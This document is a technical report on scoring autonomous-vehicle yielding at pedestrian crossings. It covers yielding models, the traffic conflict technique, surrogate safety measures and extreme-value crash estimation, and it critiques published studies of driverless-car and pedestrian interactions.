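The rate at which an approaching car widens in a pedestrian's view is small while the car is far away and climbs steeply as it gets close. A car 1.95 metres wide and four seconds away widens by about 0.52 degrees a second at 30 miles an hour, but by only 0.26 degrees a second at 60, because the faster car is twice as far away. This explains why pedestrians cross more readily in front of the faster car when the time gap is the same, a dangerous habit that a model based only on the time gap would miss.

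Tian and colleagues fitted their model to experiments in a simulator that surrounds the pedestrian with screens. The model assumes that people compare the gap in front of them with others in the traffic, so it can explain why they wait without assuming that waiting makes them reckless. It predicted participants' decisions well, but they were in no danger of being hit.

The formula can also show why a gentle yield is hard to recognize. Suppose a car going 30 miles an hour starts braking 67 metres from the crossing, at the constant rate that would stop it exactly there. After two seconds it is 43 metres away, and its image is widening by 0.65 degrees a second. That is less than the 0.93 degrees a second it would have reached at constant speed, but about twice the rate when braking began, so the car looks more threatening than it did before it slowed.

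A pedestrian may judge the gap by how long the car will take to arrive. At a constant speed, that time falls by one second every second. If the car is braking steadily to a stop at the crossing, the time it would take to arrive at its current speed falls by only half a second every second. For example, if that time is five seconds when braking starts, it will be four seconds after two seconds of braking, compared with three for a car that hasn't slowed. Pedestrians have to notice that difference before they can act on the yield, and some will wait to be sure.

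A scorer should count a yield as starting when the car begins to slow, not when the pedestrian begins to walk. The delay between the two is worth reporting separately. If pedestrians take much longer to start walking in front of one fleet's cars than another's, the first fleet's cars may be braking too gently or too late for pedestrians to tell that they are yielding. Pedestrians may also respond differently to driverless cars than to cars with drivers.

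### Adding a term for autonomous vehicles

To compare a fleet with human drivers, an analyst can record both at the same crossings and add one term to the yielding model:

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + … + *β*ₙ*x*ₙ + *γA*

*A* is 1 if the automated system was driving and 0 if a person was. The coefficient *γ* compares their odds of yielding when everything else in the model is equal. If *γ* were 0.8, the fleet's odds would be 2.2 times those of human drivers. The fleet would then have a 26 percent chance of yielding where a human driver had a 14 percent chance, and a 69 percent chance where a human driver had a 50 percent chance. Publishing these probabilities is clearer than publishing the coefficient alone.

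The answer can depend on whether the model controls for speed. Suppose human drivers approach a crossing at 35 miles an hour and autonomous vehicles keep to the limit of 30. For the woman at the kerb, the American model predicts that 9 percent of drivers will yield at 35 and 14 percent at 30. Even if *γ* were zero, the fleet would yield more often because its cars drive more slowly. Including speed in the model tests whether the fleet yields more than human drivers at the same speed, while leaving it out tests whether the fleet yields more as it actually drives, which is what matters to the pedestrian. An analyst should report both results and say which is which.

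*γ* also would not show that automation itself caused the difference. It would include the effects of the software version, the sensors, the company's policies and people's reactions to the cars' appearance. It could also reflect differences in where or when the fleet drives. If its cars mostly use a crossing at night and human drivers mostly use it by day, the model must include time of day, but if their hours hardly overlap, adding terms to the model will not make the comparison reliable. The usual margins of error are also too narrow when many encounters come from the same few crossings.

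With a single *γ*, the fleet's advantage or disadvantage, measured in odds, is the same for every pedestrian. Waymo's reliance on forward motion is a reason to doubt that. The analyst can test it by adding a term *δAB*, where *B* is 1 if the pedestrian kept walking and 0 if she stopped. The comparison with human drivers is then *γ* for pedestrians who stop and *γ* + *δ* for those who keep walking. If *γ* were −0.5 and *δ* were 1.5, the fleet would be worse than human drivers for pedestrians who stop and better for those who keep walking. An average over both groups could show no difference between the fleet and human drivers.

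## Using the conflict technique to grade encounters

A yielding rate can count a driver who slowed early the same as one who stopped a step short of the pedestrian. The traffic conflict technique distinguishes them by measuring how close each encounter came to a collision. *The development of a method for traffic safety evaluation* (Hydén, 1987) presents the classic form of the Swedish version, which observers still learn.

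### Speed and time when someone reacts

In the Swedish technique, the observer watches for the moment when someone on a collision course first brakes, swerves or jumps clear. Laureshyn and Várhelyi call that person the relevant road user. Following their manual, the observer records the relevant road user's speed at that moment, called the conflicting speed, and the number of seconds left before the collision would have happened, called the time-to-accident. Distance is easier to judge by eye than time, so observers estimate the distance to the collision point and look up the time in a table.

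If a driver travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) begins braking 15 metres from a pedestrian, the time-to-accident is 15/11.1, or 1.35 seconds.

The observer then finds the point for 40 km/h and 1.35 seconds on a diagram whose curved lines divide conflicts into numbered severity levels. More speed or less time means a higher level, and conflicts above level 26 count as serious. The curves are based on a car's ability to stop on dry asphalt. In 1.35 seconds, a car can stop easily from 15 km/h but not at all from 80 km/h. Including speed also partly accounts for how badly a collision would have hurt someone.

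To stop within 15 metres, the driver at 40 km/h has to brake at 4.1 m/s², about a third harder than the firm but comfortable rate in the scoring rule. The manual's sample results give a grade of 26 to a conflict at 32 km/h with 1.1 seconds left, which would have required almost the same braking. The 40 km/h encounter would therefore probably be graded close to the line between serious and non-serious.

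### Time-to-collision and post-encroachment time

Time-to-accident is the time-to-collision at the moment when someone reacts. Software can calculate time-to-collision for every frame of a video. For a car at distance *d* from the pedestrian's path and travelling at speed *v*,

time-to-collision = *d*/*v*

Time-to-collision applies only if the pedestrian will be in front of the car when it arrives. If, at her present pace, she will enter the car's path in *t*₁ seconds and leave it in *t*₂ seconds, then the car's distance from her path divided by its speed, *d*/*v*, must fall between *t*₁ and *t*₂. Otherwise the front of the car will miss her, and there is no time-to-collision to report.

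Post-encroachment time needs no projection, because the analyst observes both moments:

post-encroachment time = time the second party arrives − time the first party leaves

Both times refer to the patch of road where the two paths cross.

Suppose the same car is in a lane 3 metres wide, with a cycle lane between it and the kerb. A pedestrian walking at 1.2 metres per second leaves the kerb when the car is about 33 metres away. The driver starts braking 15 metres away, just as she enters the car's path. The path is 2 metres wide, so she will be in it for 1.7 seconds. If the car kept its speed, it would hit her after 1.35 seconds, which is the time-to-collision.

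The driver brakes at 4 m/s², but the car is still closing in on the pedestrian, so the time-to-collision falls to about 1.0 second before the car has slowed enough to miss her. Many researchers record this minimum rather than the value when braking began. She leaves the car's path 1.7 seconds after the driver starts braking, and the car reaches the point where she crossed at 2.3 seconds, so the post-encroachment time is 0.6 seconds.

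By then the car is travelling at only 7 km/h. The post-encroachment time would have been the same if the car had passed behind her the same number of seconds later at 40 km/h, so an analyst should always record the car's speed too.

Post-encroachment time is most useful for near misses in which the parties were not quite on a collision course and would have narrowly missed each other even if neither had reacted. Under the strict definition these aren't conflicts, but Laureshyn and Várhelyi report that accurate video often reveals such cases among the conflicts that observers had scored as serious.

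### When the pedestrian jumps back

The Swedish technique has a serious flaw for judging whether cars yield. It takes the conflicting speed from whichever road user reacts first, and near a crossing that is often the pedestrian. Using her walking speed instead of the car's speed lowers the severity grade.

Suppose the driver at 40 km/h never brakes, and the pedestrian jumps back with 1.35 seconds left. The conflicting speed is now hers, about 4 km/h. In the manual's sample results, a conflict at 9 km/h with 1.3 seconds left is graded 24, so this one would get no higher than about 24. If the driver had braked for her, the grade would be about 26. So the driver who did nothing would appear to have caused the milder conflict. If both react at the same moment, the observer grades the conflict from each side and keeps the lower grade, which will usually be the pedestrian's.

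In *Development of traffic conflicts technique for different environments* (2000), Shbeeb studied pedestrian conflicts in Sweden and Jordan and concluded that the Swedish definition seems to understate their severity, especially when the pedestrian is the relevant road user. Shbeeb proposed always using the vehicle's speed. Åse Svensson proposed lowering the threshold for serious conflicts to level 25 or 24.

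Shbeeb's correction is better for scoring autonomous vehicles. Svensson's would include more conflicts of every kind, but it would still grade a driver who never braked two levels below one who did. Even with Shbeeb's correction, a conflict between a car and a pedestrian gets the same grade as one between two cars at the same speed, as Laureshyn and Várhelyi point out, although the pedestrian has no car to protect her. Comparing pedestrian conflicts only with each other avoids that problem.

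The technique has these gaps because researchers designed it in the 1970s and 1980s mainly for conflicts between motor vehicles. Drivers avoid over 90 percent of conflicts by braking, so a scale built around braking distance suits them. It suits pedestrians less well because they can stop almost instantly.

### Measuring conflicts with software

Once software has tracked everyone's position, it can calculate both measures without anyone judging speeds by eye. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *A Real-time Evaluation Framework for Pedestrian's Potential Risk at Non-Signalized Intersections*, predicted post-encroachment time during the encounter. Their system sorts people into children, adults and cyclists and applies different rules to each. A live prediction could trigger a warning, but an analyst scoring recorded video doesn't need the prediction because both parties' actual times are available.

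Time-to-accident is harder to automate because software has to identify when the driver began to brake. Laureshyn and Várhelyi report that observers watching video largely agree on that moment, but that it is often hard to find on a graph of the car's speed. If the software puts the start of braking a quarter of a second too early, the car in the example is 17.8 metres away instead of 15, and the time-to-accident is 1.60 seconds instead of 1.35. Laureshyn and Várhelyi conclude that an automated version would need new definitions and a new validation against accidents. They also want a person to watch the clips that the software flags, and some ordinary traffic, because a program finds only what its programmers specified.

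In *A Novel Approach to Investigate Pedestrian Safety in Non-Signalized Crosswalk Environments*, Fu (2018) presents a framework, developed with Luis Miranda-Moreno and Nicolas Saunier, that connects conflict measurement with yielding. The analyst plots each encounter as a point on a graph of the car's speed against its distance from the crossing, both measured when the pedestrian shows that she wants to cross. Curves on the graph give the stopping distance at each speed. Because reaction times vary, the framework includes a band between "could stop" and "could not stop" where the driver can stop only by reacting quickly enough.

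With reaction times of 1 and 2.5 seconds as the limits and braking at 3.05 m/s², a driver travelling at 40 km/h can't stop from less than 31 metres away but can from more than 48 metres away. Failing to yield is not a violation in the nearer zone, is a violation in the farther zone, and is uncertain in between. The pedestrian's choice to cross is dangerous in the nearer zone, safe in the farther zone, and risky in between. The woman who stepped out with the car 33 metres away made a risky choice by this test, because only a driver who reacted quickly could have stopped comfortably.

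The scoring rule uses a single reaction time, so the boundary between failures and excused encounters is a line, rather than a band as in Fu. A line gives one yielding rate, which is easier to compare between fleets. The band is still worth plotting because it shows how many failures would have been excused under a slightly different assumed reaction time.

Conflict observers have mostly worked in daylight and dry weather, but autonomous vehicles carry passengers at night. Fu used thermal cameras to study crossings after dark. These cameras record heat instead of visible light, which helps privacy because faces and number plates are unrecognizable. They work less well when the asphalt is hot.

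### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Researchers are unlikely to film enough crashes at one crossing to calculate a crash rate, but they can estimate it from near misses using extreme-value statistics, which hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record. The method treats a crash as the extreme end of the same process that produces close encounters. If post-encroachment times of 2 seconds are common, 1 second unusual and half a second rare, the analyst can fit a curve to that decline and extend it to zero, where the second party arrives before the first has left.

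There are two ways to choose the data. In the block maxima approach, the analyst divides the footage into equal blocks, such as hours, and keeps the closest encounter from each. In the peaks-over-threshold approach, the analyst keeps every encounter closer than a chosen limit. For a limit of *u* seconds, the second approach gives

probability that such an encounter is a crash = (1 + *ξu*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

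The software estimates *σ*, which describes how widely the close encounters are spread below the limit, and *ξ*, which describes the shape of the curve's tail. When *ξ* is negative, the curve has an endpoint, and anything more extreme has zero probability.

Suppose that in 100 hours of video, 50 encounters have post-encroachment times under 2 seconds, and the software estimates *σ* at 0.55 and *ξ* at −0.25. The probability of a crash in each of these encounters is then (1 − 0.909)⁴, or about 0.00007. With 4,000 similar hours in a year, the expected rate is about one crash every seven years.

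If *σ* is 0.60 instead, the estimate rises to about three crashes every two years. If *σ* is 0.50, the curve stops exactly at zero and the expected number of crashes is zero. The original *σ* and 0.60 correspond to average post-encroachment times of 1.56 and 1.52 seconds among the 50 encounters. That difference is a single frame of ordinary video, and chance could easily produce it in a sample this size.

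Nazir, Ali and Haque (2025) note in *Effects of sample size on pedestrian crash risk estimation from traffic conflicts* that many researchers have worried about small samples in these models, but that the effects are still poorly understood. An analyst should at least publish the range of crash rates that fit the data, not just the best estimate.

The method also assumes that crashes and near misses have the same causes, and more data would not fix the problem if they don't. A near miss often ends without a crash because the driver saw the pedestrian and braked, though late. If many crashes happen because the driver never saw the pedestrian, a curve fitted to late braking could miss them.

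### How well conflicts predict crashes among human drivers

Researchers at Lund University, the technique's strongest advocates, describe the correlation between serious conflicts and accidents as strong and repeatedly demonstrated on large datasets. Hydén, Gaarder and Linderholm (1982), in *An Updating of the Use and Further Development of the Traffic Conflicts*, held that once researchers know this relationship, a conflict study can estimate accident risk with a known degree of uncertainty.

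In their manual, Laureshyn and Várhelyi give differing assessments of how accurately conflict counts predict accidents. They write in one chapter that a count of serious conflicts can yield an expected number of accidents "with a reasonable accuracy", citing a 1992 validation, but in the next that such conversion "is not very accurate". The first statement covers only serious conflicts, which may explain some of the difference. They also acknowledge that very few researchers have compared conflicts and accidents at the same site.

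The relationship between serious conflicts and accidents also differs from place to place. Hydén (1975), in *Relations Between Serious Conflicts and Traffic Accidents*, collected data on both at 50 intersections in Malmö. The relationship depended mainly on the kind of road user involved and the average speed of traffic. A conversion factor derived from car conflicts would therefore be wrong for pedestrians, and one derived from slow streets would be wrong for fast ones.

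Svensson's work on pedestrian conflicts casts doubt on the pyramid model, in which the mildest encounters are the most numerous. At a given site, most encounters may be of moderate severity, which makes the distribution look more like a diamond. A site with few mild encounters doesn't necessarily have few severe ones, so an analyst who counted encounters at only one severity level could rank two crossings in the wrong order.

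In *Review of Traffic Conflicts Technique Studies*, Kraay (1983) listed the main objections to the technique: researchers disagreed on what a conflict was, whether observers recorded conflicts reliably, and whether conflicts predicted accidents. Training has largely resolved the question of reliability, at least for observers who keep in practice. Whether conflicts predict accidents remains an open question for pedestrians. In 2017, Laureshyn, Johnsson and colleagues, in *Exploration of a method to validate surrogate safety measures*, were still looking for a way to validate such measures for vulnerable road users.

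Conflicts are a mediocre predictor of crashes, but noise in crash counts limits how well any measure could predict them. In the data Oppe reported, one year's crash counts correlated with another's at only about 0.65. With counts that noisy, even a perfect measure of each intersection's underlying danger would correlate with a single year's crashes at only about 0.8, the square root of 0.65. The correlation of 0.458 in the American data that Glennon and Thorson reviewed is therefore closer to the achievable maximum than it appears when compared with a perfect 1.

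The most defensible use of the conflict technique is to describe how a fleet's cars behave near pedestrians. Predicting how many people the fleet will injure each year requires far more evidence.

### A dashcam study of marked and unmarked crossings

Conflict grades and yields rarely appear in the same dataset. Sheykhfard, Haghighi and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the occurrence and severity of vehicle-pedestrian conflicts*, recorded both. They put cameras in the private cars of 52 drivers in Babol, Iran, for a week each between April 2017 and April 2018. All the crossings were uncontrolled, with a speed limit of 40 km/h. The researchers found 956 conflicts at unmarked crossings and 392 at marked ones and graded them by the Swedish technique. They call the mildest conflicts "encounters".

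| Severity group | Unmarked: conflicts | Unmarked: driver yielded | Marked: conflicts | Marked: driver yielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounter | 244 | 38 (16%) | 149 | 32 (21%) |
| Potential | 219 | 110 (50%) | 55 | 29 (53%) |
| Slight | 388 | 135 (35%) | 121 | 48 (40%) |
| Serious | 105 | 24 (23%) | 67 | 17 (25%) |
| All | 956 | 307 (32%) | 392 | 126 (32%) |

In the paper's counts, drivers yielded in 32 percent of conflicts at both marked and unmarked crossings. These counts don't support the abstract's claim that the yielding rate at unmarked crossings was about half the rate at marked ones. Within each severity group, drivers yielded slightly more often at marked crossings, but a larger share of the conflicts there were in the mildest group, in which pedestrians usually did the avoiding.

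Sheykhfard and colleagues count any manoeuvre that let the pedestrian cross first as a yield, including a lane change. At unmarked crossings, lane changes account for 76 of the 135 yields in slight conflicts. Under the scoring rule in this report, a driver who swerves around a pedestrian without slowing hasn't yielded. Counting only drivers who slowed or stopped leaves 187 yields at unmarked crossings and 79 at marked ones, or 20 percent of conflicts at each type of crossing.

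The totals of 956 conflicts at unmarked crossings and 392 at marked ones also don't prove that unmarked crossings are more dangerous, because the drivers may have met far more pedestrians at them. Laureshyn and Várhelyi recommend dividing the number of conflicts by the number of encounters to get the chance that an encounter becomes a conflict. Sheykhfard and colleagues have no count of the encounters that didn't become conflicts. In their data, 17 percent of conflicts at marked crossings were serious, compared with 11 percent at unmarked ones, which fits poorly with their conclusion that drivers behave better at marked crossings.

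The most useful result for a yielding study is that drivers yielded least often in the mildest conflicts, as the columns of yields show. Severe conflicts are therefore not simply failures to yield. At unmarked crossings, the pedestrian reacted first in 193 of the 244 mildest conflicts, for example by stopping or going back. Drivers yielded in 24 of the 105 serious conflicts there, usually by braking suddenly to a stop.

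### Autonomous and human-driven cars in the Argoverse 2 data

Researchers have begun to apply conflict measures to autonomous vehicles. *Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions* (Alozi and Hussein, 2022) fitted extreme-value models to real conflicts between autonomous vehicles and pedestrians. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, May 2026) compared autonomous vehicles directly with human-driven cars, using Argoverse 2, an open dataset of 250,000 11-second driving scenes from six American cities.

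Pu and colleagues label the car that collected the data as the autonomous vehicle and every other vehicle as human-driven. They don't state whether software or a person was driving the data-collection car in each scene. Its roof carried conspicuous sensors, so pedestrians may have recognized it as a test car either way. The study therefore compares a car that looks autonomous with cars that don't. Argo AI, which built the test cars, closed in 2022, so the results don't describe any fleet now on the road.

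To find dangerous interactions, the researchers first kept pairs of vehicles and pedestrians whose paths came within 10 centimetres of each other, though not necessarily at the same moment. They then calculated a version of time-to-collision that lets the car follow a curve and the pedestrian change pace, since a straight-line projection would get a turning car's path wrong. They kept cases in which that time stayed below 5 seconds for at least one second, which left 411 interactions with the data-collection car and 2,404 with other vehicles.

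In these real interactions, pedestrians walked more slowly near the data-collection car, averaging 1.08 metres per second compared with 1.28 near other vehicles. They also appeared to react sooner. Pu and colleagues define reaction time as the delay at which the pedestrian's acceleration best matches the car's earlier acceleration. This is a strange measure, because a pedestrian may need to stop when a car speeds up. The difference in walking speed is easier to interpret, but it could reflect where the data-collection car drove as well as how it looked.

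The safety findings come from simulation. The researchers trained one model of pedestrian behaviour on each set of interactions and used the models to generate 29,934 dangerous sequences for each type of vehicle. They counted a sequence as a conflict if the time-to-collision fell below 2 seconds. At the highest speeds they compared, 77 percent of sequences with the autonomous vehicle became conflicts, compared with 85 percent of those with human-driven vehicles. The pedestrian gave way in 46 percent of sequences with the autonomous vehicle and 37 percent of those with human-driven vehicles.

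Pu and colleagues attribute the second result to pedestrians' caution. Either the pedestrian or the vehicle gave way in every sequence in that analysis, so the autonomous vehicle gave way in 54 percent of its sequences and human-driven vehicles in 63 percent of theirs. Taken at face value, the results show that the autonomous vehicle had fewer conflicts but also yielded less often. Both could be true if pedestrians avoided conflicts by letting it go first.

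Neither figure should be taken at face value, however. In the simulation, only the pedestrian responds. The vehicle replays a recorded path, so when it slows near a simulated pedestrian, it is repeating what it did when it was recorded. The simulation therefore can't measure whether a vehicle would yield. The speeds are also unusual for a crossing. The conflict rates cover vehicles travelling at no more than 4 metres per second (9 miles an hour), and the most common simulated pedestrian moves at more than 2 metres per second, nearly twice the average in the real interactions.

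Even without simulation, the selection rule would have made it impossible to calculate a yielding rate. A pedestrian who waits at the kerb while a car passes never crosses its path, so the encounter is left out of the data. These pedestrians are missing for both types of vehicle, so nobody can tell from the data which type made more of them wait.

### Severity and compliance

Whether a car yielded and how close the encounter came to a collision are separate facts, and every combination of the two occurs.

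| | No conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Car yields** | A car at 30 miles an hour starts braking gently 67 metres away, and the pedestrian walks across. | A car at 40 km/h brakes hard from 15 metres, and the pedestrian crosses 0.6 seconds ahead of it. |
| **Car fails to yield** | A car at 30 miles an hour is 60 metres away when a pedestrian reaches the kerb. It holds its speed and passes while she waits. | A car holds its speed after a pedestrian steps out, and she jumps back. |

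The bottom left cell shows the most common way drivers break a rule that protects people waiting at the kerb, and the conflict technique doesn't record it.

The top right cell has the opposite problem. The driver had just enough room to stop when the pedestrian stepped off the kerb, and the pedestrian cleared the lane without changing pace before the car arrived, so the encounter counts as a yield in the rate measured from the first step. But it is a forced yield, so it would count as a failure in the rate measured from the pedestrian's arrival at the kerb, provided that the driver could also have stopped then. The encounter's severity is the same under either rate.

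Combining the two measures into one score would hide these differences. If the score added one point for each yield and subtracted one for each conflict, a car that drove past a waiting pedestrian would score zero, and so would one that braked late but let her cross. The pedestrian has to wait in the first case and is frightened in the second, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other.

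### What conflict grades add to a yielding rate

The conflict technique is mainly useful for distinguishing good yields from bad ones. Two fleets could each yield in 80 of 100 opportunities, with conflicts in 2 of the first fleet's yields and 30 of the second's. Their yielding rates would be identical, but most people would rather cross in front of the first fleet. Publishing the time-to-collision when each car began to brake, or noting that there was no collision course, would let readers see this difference without having to agree on a threshold for a "serious" conflict.

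Failures to yield can be graded too. A pedestrian who waits for a car to pass loses a few seconds, while one who has to jump back could have died. The analyst should grade these encounters by the car's speed, as Shbeeb proposed, and the time left before a collision when the pedestrian reacted. Using the pedestrian's speed instead would give the lowest severity grades to encounters in which the driver did nothing to avoid her.

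Conflict grades also cover encounters that the yielding rate leaves out. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb 20 metres in front of a car travelling at 30 miles an hour, the encounter doesn't count towards the yielding rate because the car had no fair chance to yield. But a car that brakes at once may slow to a survivable speed before reaching them, or may miss them. A car that reacts a second later is more likely to hit them, and at a higher speed. An autonomous vehicle's quick reactions ought to help most in these cases, but the yielding rate can't show whether they do.

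The obstacle to using the conflict technique is the amount of video it requires. Laureshyn and Várhelyi recommend filming a site in a European city for at least a week. If one car in 50 is autonomous, an analyst would have to film the same crossing for about a year to record as many conflicts with autonomous vehicles as a one-week study records with all traffic. Researchers can't shorten this time by staging crossings, because a tester who follows the safety rules steps back before a serious conflict can develop. They can instead film many crossings at once, or use the cars' own logs after checking them against roadside video.

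## Where assumptions about human drivers fail

Gap models, yielding models and conflict grades rely on assumptions about how pedestrians behave around a car, what a yield looks like, why a driver fails to stop and how dangerous a near miss is. Any of these assumptions can be wrong when software is driving, and the resulting errors can raise or lower a fleet's score.

### How pedestrians treat a driverless car

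Comparing an autonomous fleet with human drivers at the same crossing works only if pedestrians behave the same way toward both. Someone who believes a driverless car will always stop has a reason to step out in front of it, while someone who distrusts the software may hang back. Ye and colleagues list vehicle type among the many factors that affect which gaps in traffic people accept.

Engineers worry most about bolder pedestrians. They use the term "freezing robot problem" for the kind of standstill that Changing Lanes predicted. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, April 2026) reported a test of one possible remedy. The researchers programmed a small self-driving vehicle to compete for priority, using a model based on the game of chicken. Whenever the vehicle and a pedestrian were on course to arrive together, the software chose between full speed and half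 speed, partly at random. Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of the vehicle. The researchers recorded 572 contested moments, and the pedestrian went first in 57 percent of them.

That figure is weak evidence of how bold the participants were. After each crossing, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and farther back if the pedestrian had lost, which pushes the result toward an even split regardless of who takes part. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps to match its speed. They also knew that a passenger could cut the power. The passenger made three emergency stops, and the participants involved later said they had been testing the passenger and would otherwise have been less aggressive.

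The model expresses how bad a collision or near-contact is as an equivalent delay in seconds. The participants' behaviour fitted a value of only three seconds, though the vehicle's software assumed 100. People will evidently contest priority with a slow vehicle they know won't hurt them. They may not do so with a taxi travelling at 30 miles an hour, and the experiment had no human-driven vehicle for comparison.

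The 2016 field study *Ghost Driver*, by Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, found that people changed their behaviour little when a car appeared to have no driver. The researchers hid a driver inside a costume shaped like a car seat, added sensors and "Stanford Autonomous Car" stickers to the car, and drove it around the Stanford campus. They filmed 67 people, 49 of them where a car park exit crosses a sidewalk and the rest at a traffic circle used mainly by cyclists. Of the 30 people they interviewed, 24 had noticed that the car seemed to have no driver and 26 thought it was driving itself. Only two of the 67 clearly avoided passing in front of it, both on a day when the driver was deliberately stopping late and then edging forward again.

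The researchers never ran the same car with its driver visible, so they had to judge for themselves from the video what counted as "normal" behaviour. Most people presumably encountered the car only once, as a novelty, on a campus in Silicon Valley, so the study can't show how people behave after a hundred encounters.

*Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (Zou, Ogle and colleagues, 2023) reports that coloured lights on automated cars changed how long people waited to cross in virtual reality. Fifty people crossed a simulated four-lane road where they had no right of way. The automated cars slowed only for someone who had reached their path. When the cars showed a yellow light, which meant that they were open to negotiation, people waited 1.8 seconds less at the kerb than when the same cars showed no light. In another version,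 some cars travelled in platoons with blue lights and never stopped. People then waited 2.1 seconds longer than with yellow lights alone, or about as long as with no lights. The researchers had taught the participants what the colours meant, and pedestrians on a real street get no such training.

Pedestrians may also behave differently as they gain experience. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated pedestrian in traffic that did not yield, then retrained it in traffic that yielded much more. Afterwards it hesitated less and seldom ran or stepped back. The new traffic was also slower and lighter, so yielding may not explain the whole change. But if real people learn in a similar way, a fleet's past driving will affect how pedestrians behave around its cars, and its yielding score could change even if the software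 stays the same.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. The same software meets two crowds of 100 pedestrians, and every car has room to stop. In each crowd, the car will slow for 40 people whatever they do. It won't slow for the other 60 if they wait, but it stops for half of those who step out. Of those 60, 10 step out in the cautious crowd and 40 in the bold one. In the bold crowd, 15 of the 40 people the car would have slowed for anyway also step out before it begins to slow, so those yields become forced.

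| | Cautious crowd | Bold crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Car slows before she steps out | 40 | 25 |
| She steps out first, then the car stops | 5 | 35 |
| She steps out first, and the car keeps going | 5 | 20 |
| She waits, and the car passes | 50 | 20 |
| **Yielding rate from the kerb** | 40 of 100 (40%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| **Yielding rate from the first step** | 45 of 50 (90%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| **Pedestrians who went first** | 45% | 60% |

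The yielding rate measured from the kerb falls because bold pedestrians give the car no time to slow on its own, so fewer yields are counted. The rate measured from the first step falls because the denominator grows from 50 to 80, and the car was not going to slow in the added encounters. A plain count of who went first, however, makes the software look better. Cautious pedestrians can also change the denominator of the kerb rate, since someone who refuses one gap is still waiting when the next car arrives, which adds another yielding opportunity.

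Staged crossings solve most of these problems. In ordinary traffic, scorers can record how many seconds each pedestrian waits before her first step, then compare the fleet with human drivers in cases where pedestrians waited about as long. The hidden-driver method could also isolate the effect of the car's appearance if the same person drove the same car past the same crossing with and without the costume. Analysts should repeat these measurements every few months because pedestrians may still be getting used to the cars.

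### What a yield looks like

Human drivers often brake late, and coders learn to look for signs of it, such as the dip of a car's front end. An automated car may start slowing while a pedestrian is still walking up to the kerb, and never brake hard.

Suppose a pedestrian reaches the kerb when a car doing 30 miles an hour is 60 metres from the crossing. At that speed the car would arrive in 4.5 seconds. Instead it brakes for four seconds at 1.5 m/s², half the firm but comfortable rate, then holds 17 miles an hour and arrives after 6.5 seconds. The pedestrian hesitates for two seconds, sets off, and clears the near lane at five seconds. Without braking, the car would have reached the crossing before she cleared the lane, so its slowing let her cross first.

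San Francisco's procedure would record a failure to yield because the car never stopped. The test used at the Aachen crossing, which separated yields from ordinary slowing by the car's lowest speed, would probably miss the yield too. A camera covering only the last 40 metres would first show the car at about 24 miles an hour, so it would seem to have been slow all along. All three errors make a fleet that yields early seem to yield less often than it does, and the early yielding may be deliberate. Zou and colleagues cite research in which it improved traffic flow because the cars could speed up again without having fully stopped.

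If a fleet's cars slow for empty crosswalks, as drivers did in Aachen, a scorer may make the opposite error and credit yields that never happened. One test deals with both errors. The scorer takes the car's speed when the pedestrian reached the kerb, works out when the car would have reached the crossing had it held that speed, and checks whether the pedestrian would have cleared the lane first. If not, and the car slowed enough for her to do so, it yielded. The camera's view should begin well before the 80-metre mark.

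Pedestrians also have to interpret the car's movement. Wang and colleagues show data from an earlier experiment in which people set off sooner when a fast-approaching car stopped eight metres short of the crossing than when it stopped four metres short. The car that stopped farther back had also braked earlier, so people may have been responding to the stopping distance or the earlier braking.

A stop doesn't always show that a car is yielding, however. *Walking with Robots* (2026) recounts how Brown and colleagues analysed online videos of self-driving cars and described a "halting problem": the cars often stop where nobody can tell whether they are yielding. Some seemed to wait for another car, then moved off just as it did. Rothenbücher and colleagues saw a similar problem with pedestrians, who paused, slowed down and looked for a driver when the researchers' car edged forward after stopping.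 A scorer should therefore check that the car stayed back until the pedestrian was clear. A car that restarts and makes the pedestrian stop or retreat has failed to yield, by the reasoning in *People v. Hahn*.

External displays can help pedestrians recognize a yield. In *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested 32 people in virtual reality with a car that approached at 7 metres per second, began braking 15 metres away and stopped 2.5 metres from them. Without a display, people started to cross an average of 6.9 seconds after first looking at the car. The car took about six seconds to go from its starting point to a standstill, so the average participant waited until it had stopped. When the car showed the word "WALK" from 25 metres away, people started to cross after an average of 5.4 seconds. The average was 4.8 seconds when the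 car showed the word only if its software detected a conflict over who would go first.

This gain came with some loss of attention to other traffic. Participants rated their attention to their surroundings at 7.3 out of 10 without a display, 7.0 with the selective display, and 6.3 with the display that came on at a fixed distance. On a real street, a person who follows a "WALK" message could step in front of a human driver in the next lane.

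Warnings may lead pedestrians to let the vehicle go first. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025), pedestrians stopped and gave way to an automated vehicle on a fixed track more often when it gave a warning, though there were too few such cases to analyse their time-to-collision. A fleet could therefore clear its own path by sounding a warning at crosswalks. Scorers should judge whether a car yielded by its movement, without giving credit for a display or treating the pedestrian's pause as permission to go.

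Eye contact creates a subtler bias, because it can influence only human drivers. Rothenbücher and colleagues cite a field experiment in which drivers stopped more often for pedestrians who stared at them. In the staged crossing, the tester has to look at the approaching car for safety, which probably raises the baseline rate at which human drivers yield. If the tester wore sunglasses for every vehicle, they could watch traffic without making eye contact.

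### Why the car kept going

When a human driver passes a waiting pedestrian, people usually assume the driver saw her and chose not to stop. An autonomous vehicle may pass her because its software didn't detect her, because it detected her but predicted that she would stay where she was, or because it predicted that she would cross and still planned to pass first. All three cases look the same on video, with the car holding its speed.

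In *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024), participants often assumed that a car that didn't yield had not recognized them, especially if it had stopped for somebody else. Waymo's account of how its cars judge intent suggests that the car's prediction of what the pedestrian would do is a likelier explanation for what happened at Fowler's crosswalk than a failure to recognize them.

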